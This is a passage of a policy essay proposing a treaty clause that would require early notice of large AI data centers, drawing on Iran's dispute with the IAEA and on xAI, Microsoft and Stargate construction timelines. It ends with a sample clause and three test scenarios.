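| Notice due 180 days before operation | 58 days before construction | 550 days into construction |
| Warning if notice is due when construction starts | 122 days | 730 days |
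| Shortest time from questionnaire to operation | 302 days | 910 days |
| Questionnaire period compared with construction time | 148 percent | 25 percent |

The two-year case is close to the 24 months xAI had been told to expect. SpaceX's filing reportedly also uses a benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site on undeveloped land.

The last row of the table overstates the delay for a company that would have spent those 180 days on designs, permits and a power connection anyway. A two-year project might lose no time. But in Memphis, xAI began construction at most 54 days after its talks with local officials started. If it had submitted a questionnaire on 1 March 2024, it could not have started building until 28 August. In fact, 25,000 chips were already running at the site by then.

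The deadline of 180 days before operation would also have been hard to meet in Memphis. Counting back from 2 September puts the deadline at 6 March, around the time the talks began. If the rule counted from the first 25,000 chips instead, the deadline would have been 13 February, before the talks started. xAI would then have had to delay the opening or report a data center that might not yet have had a site.

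In a project this fast, the early trigger and the late one give similar amounts of warning. If xAI decided to build in Memphis between 1 March and 24 April, notice on the day of the decision would have come 131 to 185 days before the full cluster was running, compared with 180 days under the 180-day rule. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, notice at the decision would have come at least 1,007 days ahead, but the 180-day rule would have let Microsoft wait until 18 October 2025, when 82 percent of the construction time had passed.

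A deadline set a fixed number of days before operation also moves when the schedule changes, as it does for a nuclear plant. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Hyperion's first phase to start operating in January 2028, so a 180-day notice would have been due in July or early August 2027. Epoch AI's newer estimate for the start of operation is 31 December 2028, which moves the deadline to 4 July 2028.

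The Commerce Department's proposal instead combined a six-month window with fixed reporting dates of 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. If it had applied to xAI in 2024, a plan that existed by 15 April would have been reportable that day, nine days before construction began and 140 days before the full cluster was running. If xAI had decided on 16 April, it would not have had to report until 15 July, in the middle of construction and only 49 days before the full cluster was running.

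For a slower project, the date of the first report depends on what "developing" a cluster means, which the proposal does not define. With the six-month window, the first report for Abilene would have been due on 15 January 2024 if developing began with land clearing in May 2024. If developing meant installing the computers, which Oracle began delivering in June 2025, the report would have been due a year later, on 15 January 2025.

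Expansions can be even faster than new sites. xAI says it doubled Colossus 1 to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Epoch AI finds that 200,000 chips were not running until February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000, so xAI may have used a different starting date or counted chips that were not yet running. On xAI's figure, notice 180 days before the expansion was ready would have been due on 6 June 2024, one day after the public first heard about the original project.

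## What Iran's case suggests for a data center notice clause

A deadline counted in days works badly when a company can build a data center in four months. Iran's dispute with the IAEA is relevant to the other parts of a notice rule: which document contains it, whether a government can drop it, which event starts the notice period, and what happens when notice is late. No treaty yet requires early notice of planned AI data centers, so each conclusion below about data centers is an inference from the nuclear record.

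### How far the comparison holds

Nuclear plants are few. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

The number of data centers a clause would cover depends mostly on its threshold. The draft treaty covers any cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each counts as one H100, those chips could in theory form almost 1.2 million clusters of 17. With a threshold of 10,000 chips, the maximum falls to 2,020 sites, and the real number would be much lower because some sites hold 100,000 or more. An agency of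 the IAEA's size could probably keep track of that many sites.

A government usually knows about a nuclear plant because it owns or licenses it. But private companies build most AI data centers, and the national government may have no part in the decision. A treaty binds governments, so each one would need a domestic law requiring companies to report to it first. The United States passed such a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Scher and colleagues point out.

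An ordinary data center can become an AI data center late in its life, and this is the difference from nuclear plants that a notice clause would find hardest to handle. An enrichment plant needs special piping long before any uranium arrives, but a hall with enough power and cooling can hold ordinary servers one year and AI chips the next. A rule that applied only to decisions to build would have missed Meta's Prometheus site, which Meta converted to AI years after starting it.

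Data centers are easier to deal with in one respect, because they are much easier to see than centrifuges in a tunnel. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

### What writers on AI take from the IAEA

Researchers have drawn on IAEA safeguards mainly for ideas about inspections and accounting, and much less for early notice. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concluded that, with enough preparation, the main obstacles to verifying rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialized chips would be no worse than those governments had overcome in nuclear arms control. For example, nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of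 their nuclear weapon bases.

Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete system whose powers can grow. Iran's case shows a risk of this approach. A state that must accept each new power separately can later try to withdraw its acceptance.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the computing that operators declare and making sure there is no undeclared computing. A notice clause mostly helps with declared sites. It helps against undeclared sites only by making the failure to report one a violation in itself.

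Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus less on hidden sites than on controlling known ones. Their tables list chip registries, usage reports and inspections, but have no category for announcing a data center before construction. The closest equivalent in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a duty to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. At Colossus 1, where the first rack reached the floor 19 days before training began, this rule would have given at least 33 days' warning before training. Such short notice can be enough under the draft treaty because an international body would have to approve every transfer.

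Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools. Krawec gives a low feasibility rating to a confidential list of the hardware in each data center, because it requires a central body with the power to demand it. A public database of news, company announcements and shipping records is rated high, since researchers could start it without anyone's consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation. A treaty clause is therefore a long way off, but a national law could use much of the same wording sooner.

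Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison is useful at all. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that the comparison was distorting the debate about regulation. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, makes a fuller case. It argues that AI has uses across the economy, depends on no input as controllable as enriched uranium, and gives a country advantages by degrees, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not. Smugglers have already brought advanced chips into China despite American export controls.

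These objections are strong against a system meant to stop AI from spreading, but weaker against a notice clause, which doesn't stop anyone from building. However, the essay also points out that better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, and that does affect a notice clause. If developers learn to train dangerous models at small sites, a clause that covers only large sites won't apply to them.

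Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but tests of an AI model can only show that it has an ability, never that it lacks one. A notice clause avoids this problem by covering buildings and chips, which inspectors can count, but they would learn nothing from it about what the models can do.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. It concluded that the comparison can help even where AI and nuclear technology differ, partly because nuclear failures show what to avoid. Iran's dispute is most useful as an example of what to avoid.

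### Put the deadline in the treaty itself

Iran's objection about ratification and Joyner's doubt that the deadline was binding both depended on the deadline being in the Subsidiary Arrangements rather than in the safeguards agreement itself.

The drawback of putting the deadline in a treaty is that it would be hard to change. The IAEA could move to an earlier deadline after 1992 because the deadline was in a document that is easy to change. Baker finds that nuclear safeguards improved faster where a majority vote was enough, while changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still apply in fewer states. AI hardware changes quickly, so a number in a treaty could be out of date before all the legislatures had voted on it.

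The solution is probably to put the duty to give notice and the events that trigger it in the treaty, and the size threshold in a binding annex. A duty that starts with the decision to build does not need revision when construction gets faster, but a threshold counted in chips will need to be revised. Scher and colleagues divide their draft in much the same way. The main text sets the deadlines, and in an emergency the head of the technical body can change the thresholds for thirty days, after which the United States and China must both approve the change.

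### Say whether a party can suspend it

Iran and the IAEA have disagreed for nineteen years about whether Iran could suspend modified Code 3.1. One sentence in the safeguards agreement could have settled the legal question, though it might not have changed Iran's behavior.

A complete ban on suspension might keep governments from joining. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects them to want a way out because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields. Arms control offers a precedent for a written exception. Baker notes that the START I treaty of 1991 let the United States and the Soviet Union suspend almost all of its verification while they dispersed their nuclear forces in a crisis, because neither would accept limits on protecting those forces.

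A data center clause needs a much narrower exception. If a site were under attack, the government could postpone a visit there for a fixed time, but it would still have to report new sites. This would address the danger Iran cited in 2007.

Members also need to decide how much warning a country must give before leaving the whole treaty. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest large data center so far took about that long to build, and members need to be free to respond by the time a country outside the agreement could finish one. This makes sense for a treaty that limits AI training, but a notice clause sets no limits, so a member could race a rival at full speed while still reporting its own sites. Twelve months' warning would therefore place little burden on members, and it is longer than either of xAI's Memphis sites took to go from first construction work to operation.

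Even when an agreement has a written exit clause, a party's withdrawal can be disputed. The NPT lets a state leave on 90 days' notice if it explains which extraordinary events led it to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. If a party only has to send a dated letter, without reasons, the others have less to argue about.

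### Tie the decision to something visible

Outsiders can still only estimate when Iran decided to build Fordow, and companies decide just as privately. A notice clause should therefore list outward events alongside the decision and make notice due at whichever comes first. Each of these events leaves a dated record with someone other than the company:

| Event | Who else can date it | Main weakness |
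|---|---|---|
| Permit application | Local authority | Some places require few permits |
| Request for a power connection | Utility | A company may approach several utilities before it chooses a site |
| Land clearing or building work | Anyone with satellite images | The building's purpose may be unclear |
| Order for AI chips | Supplier | The company may not yet have assigned the chips to a site |
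| Delivery of AI chips | Supplier and carrier | Training can start within weeks |

Companies could avoid some of these triggers by generating their own power or ordering chips through a subsidiary. Avoiding all of them would be difficult, though, because every AI data center needs chips and very few firms make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all the advanced processors. The essay in AI Frontiers predicts that Chinese firms will eventually reduce this concentration, which would make suppliers' records less complete.

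If the list included only visible events, a company could finish its plans in secret and owe no notice until it filed the first form. Keeping the decision to build on the list also means that a contract or memo that surfaces years later can prove a violation.

### Ask for little at first

Modified Code 3.1 met most of the objections governments raised in 1992 by keeping the first notice short. A one-page notice would be enough for a data center, giving the operator, location, planned power, rough number of chips and expected opening date. A company needs most of these details anyway before it can ask for a power connection.

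The later nuclear stages would be too slow for a project like xAI's in Memphis, so an event could trigger each stage after the first instead. The operator would send plans of the building, power supply and cooling when work begins, and a list of chips before switching them on. These triggers would also be more precise than the wording of Code 3.1.3.

A government could send the short notice and then nothing else, as Iran has done with its enrichment plant at Isfahan. The clause therefore needs to do more than request the rest of the information.

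### Attach a right to visit and a consequence

By the IAEA Legal Adviser's reasoning in 2009, a state could fare better by hiding a plant than by declaring it and then keeping inspectors out. A data center clause could remove this incentive by letting inspectors visit any place where there is evidence of an unreported site, and by making failure to report a site as serious a breach as keeping inspectors out.

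Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, so that nobody would have to prove what is inside a facility. Visits may matter even more for AI now than for nuclear plants. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet.

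Finding a consequence that works is harder. The IAEA's Board judged similar failures by Iran and Syria differently, and Rost observes that consequences for Iran took decades to come. Ford's objection suggests that a penalty that ends as soon as the notice arrives would also achieve little.

For an AI company, the most effective penalty for late notice is probably lost time. The clause could forbid an operator to run a site until 90 days after the agency receives the first notice. If xAI had given notice when construction began in Memphis on 24 April 2024, the wait would have ended on 23 July and would not have delayed its first 25,000 chips, which were running on 11 August. Notice six weeks later, on 5 June, the day of the public announcement, would have kept those chips idle until 3 September, a delay of 23 days.

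A government might refuse to enforce a notice clause against its own leading company, and no wording can prevent that. Other governments could respond by stopping exports of AI chips to the site. This gives them some influence even over the United States, since Nvidia designs its chips there but depends on factories in Taiwan to make them. It is unclear whether Taiwan would ever cut off American companies.

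### What early notice costs

Companies will worry about commercial secrecy, because a leaked notice could reveal to a competitor where they plan to buy land and power. Permit filings already reveal much of this in some places, but usually later than a notice would. The chip list and the building plans are more sensitive. According to a 1998 IAEA history that Baker quotes, no government had ever complained about a leak of safeguards information. Iran has complained since, so an AI agency could not count on avoiding such complaints.

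Some methods from nuclear inspections would reduce the risk of exposing secrets. Under the New START treaty, Russia and the United States put soft covers over the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspectors could count racks of chips in a similar way. Belfield proposes inspecting only the largest data center clusters and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets.

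A register of decisions to build will also include projects that companies later abandon. A government could add fictitious sites to keep inspectors busy, much as Iran announced ten enrichment plants without saying where they would be. The clause could require the operator to confirm each project every 90 days or lose the project's place in the register and the credit for early notice. Scher and colleagues use the same interval for updating their register of chips.

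**Delay** should be small for a company that reports promptly, but the 90-day wait is almost as long as the fastest projects take. xAI says it doubled Colossus 1 in 92 days. If companies learn to build in under 90 days, the wait will delay even those that follow the rules, so its length should be set in the annex with the threshold.

The most serious drawback is that an attacker can use a register as a target list. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and drone debris damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate site in the Emirates but did not strike it. An attacker can find a large finished data center without a register, but early notice reveals the location before there is anything to see, and the plans show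 where power and cooling enter the building.

Some supporters of an AI treaty consider this vulnerability useful. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather AI chips in declared sites partly because other governments could then disable them more easily. A government that expects this has good reason to report late or not at all. Iran's experience will not reassure it, because Israel and the United States bombed plants that Iran had declared and the IAEA had inspected for years. A notice clause therefore needs a promise not to attack reported sites. Governments might break that promise in a war, but without it, reporting a site honestly would seem unwise.

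### A sample clause

The following draft combines these points. Its threshold is the size at which satellites can reliably detect a site, so that the agency has a fair chance of noticing an unreported one.

1. A covered site is a data center, or a group of linked data centers, that an operator plans to equip with AI chips equal to at least 10,000 H100s. A binding annex contains this threshold and the waiting period in paragraph 4, and the parties may change both by a two-thirds vote.
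2. Each party shall notify the agency within 14 days of the earliest of these events: a decision to build a covered site or convert a building into one, an application for a permit or power connection, the start of work, or an order or delivery of AI chips for the site.
3. The first notice shall give the operator, location, planned power, approximate number of chips and expected opening date. The party shall supply building, power and cooling plans when work begins, and a list of chips before the site operates.
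4. No operator may run AI chips at a covered site until 90 days after the agency receives the first notice.
5. Inspectors may visit any covered site, and any place where evidence points to an unreported one. A party may postpone a visit for up to 60 days if the site is under attack, but shall show inspectors the plans elsewhere in the meantime.
6. No party may suspend or change this article alone. A party may leave the treaty on 12 months' written notice, without giving reasons.
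7. Late notice and refusal of a visit are breaches of this treaty. The agency shall report them to all parties within 30 days, and the parties shall stop exports of AI chips to the site until the breach ends.
8. No party may attack or sabotage a site that another party has reported and has not closed to inspectors.

### Three tests

**A government withdraws its consent.** Suppose a government writes on 1 March 2031 that it is suspending the clause because its parliament never voted on it. The letter has no effect under paragraph 6, and parliament already approved the deadline when it approved the treaty. If the government instead gives notice that day that it is leaving the treaty, it remains bound until 1 March 2032.

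Suppose a company in that country then decides on 1 June 2031 to build a covered site, and starts work the same day. If it built as fast as Colossus 1 was built, the full site would be running on 10 October, well within the notice period, so the agency could visit before and after it opened. If it built at the speed of the Stargate site in Abilene, the site would open on 26 September 2032. The agency would have the early plans but would lose access almost seven months before the opening. A company that waited until 2 March 2032 to decide would have no obligations under the clause.

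The government could also ignore the clause and stay in the treaty, as Iran might have done under any wording. The clause would only deprive the government of the arguments about ratification and suspension that Iran has used since 2007.

Suppose a company opens a general-purpose data center in 2030 and converts it to house AI chips in 2032. The clause requires notice when the company decides on the conversion or orders chips for the building, so it covers a case like Prometheus.

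A company that buys chips in bulk and decides late where to install them is harder to deal with. Until the chips arrive, it can say that the building is not meant for AI, much as Iran could say that an empty tunnel had no nuclear purpose. If the company gives notice on the day the first rack arrives and could start training 19 days later, paragraph 4 keeps the chips idle for another 71 days. That delay is expensive enough to make most companies choose a site sooner.

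The company could also put 9,000 chips in each of several buildings. The clause counts linked data centers together, but satellites cannot show whether two buildings are working on the same model. The agency would need network records or a whistleblower to prove that they are.

**A government declares a site but keeps inspectors out.** Suppose the government gives the first notice on time, then refuses every visit because it fears an attack. Iran has done something similar at Isfahan, where the IAEA had planned its first visit for 13 June 2025. If the clause had applied there, the 60-day postponement would have ended on 12 August. After that, refusing a visit would have been a breach whether or not anyone could show what was inside.

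This would have been harsh on Iran in one respect, since the danger was real and the bombing resumed in 2026. But Iran could have shown the plans somewhere else. Paragraph 8 would also have applied to the attackers if they were parties, because Iran had reported the plant and agreed to a visit on the day the bombing began.

The clause still would not get inspectors into the building. They could learn something about an above-ground data center from its cooling equipment and power lines, but they might know as little about one in a tunnel with its own generators as the IAEA knows about Isfahan. The export ban in paragraph 7 would also come too late if the chips had already arrived. It would be better to require a first visit before suppliers deliver any chips. A government that kept inspectors out of a site would then get no chips for it from suppliers, although a country that makes its own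 AI chips could still fill the site.
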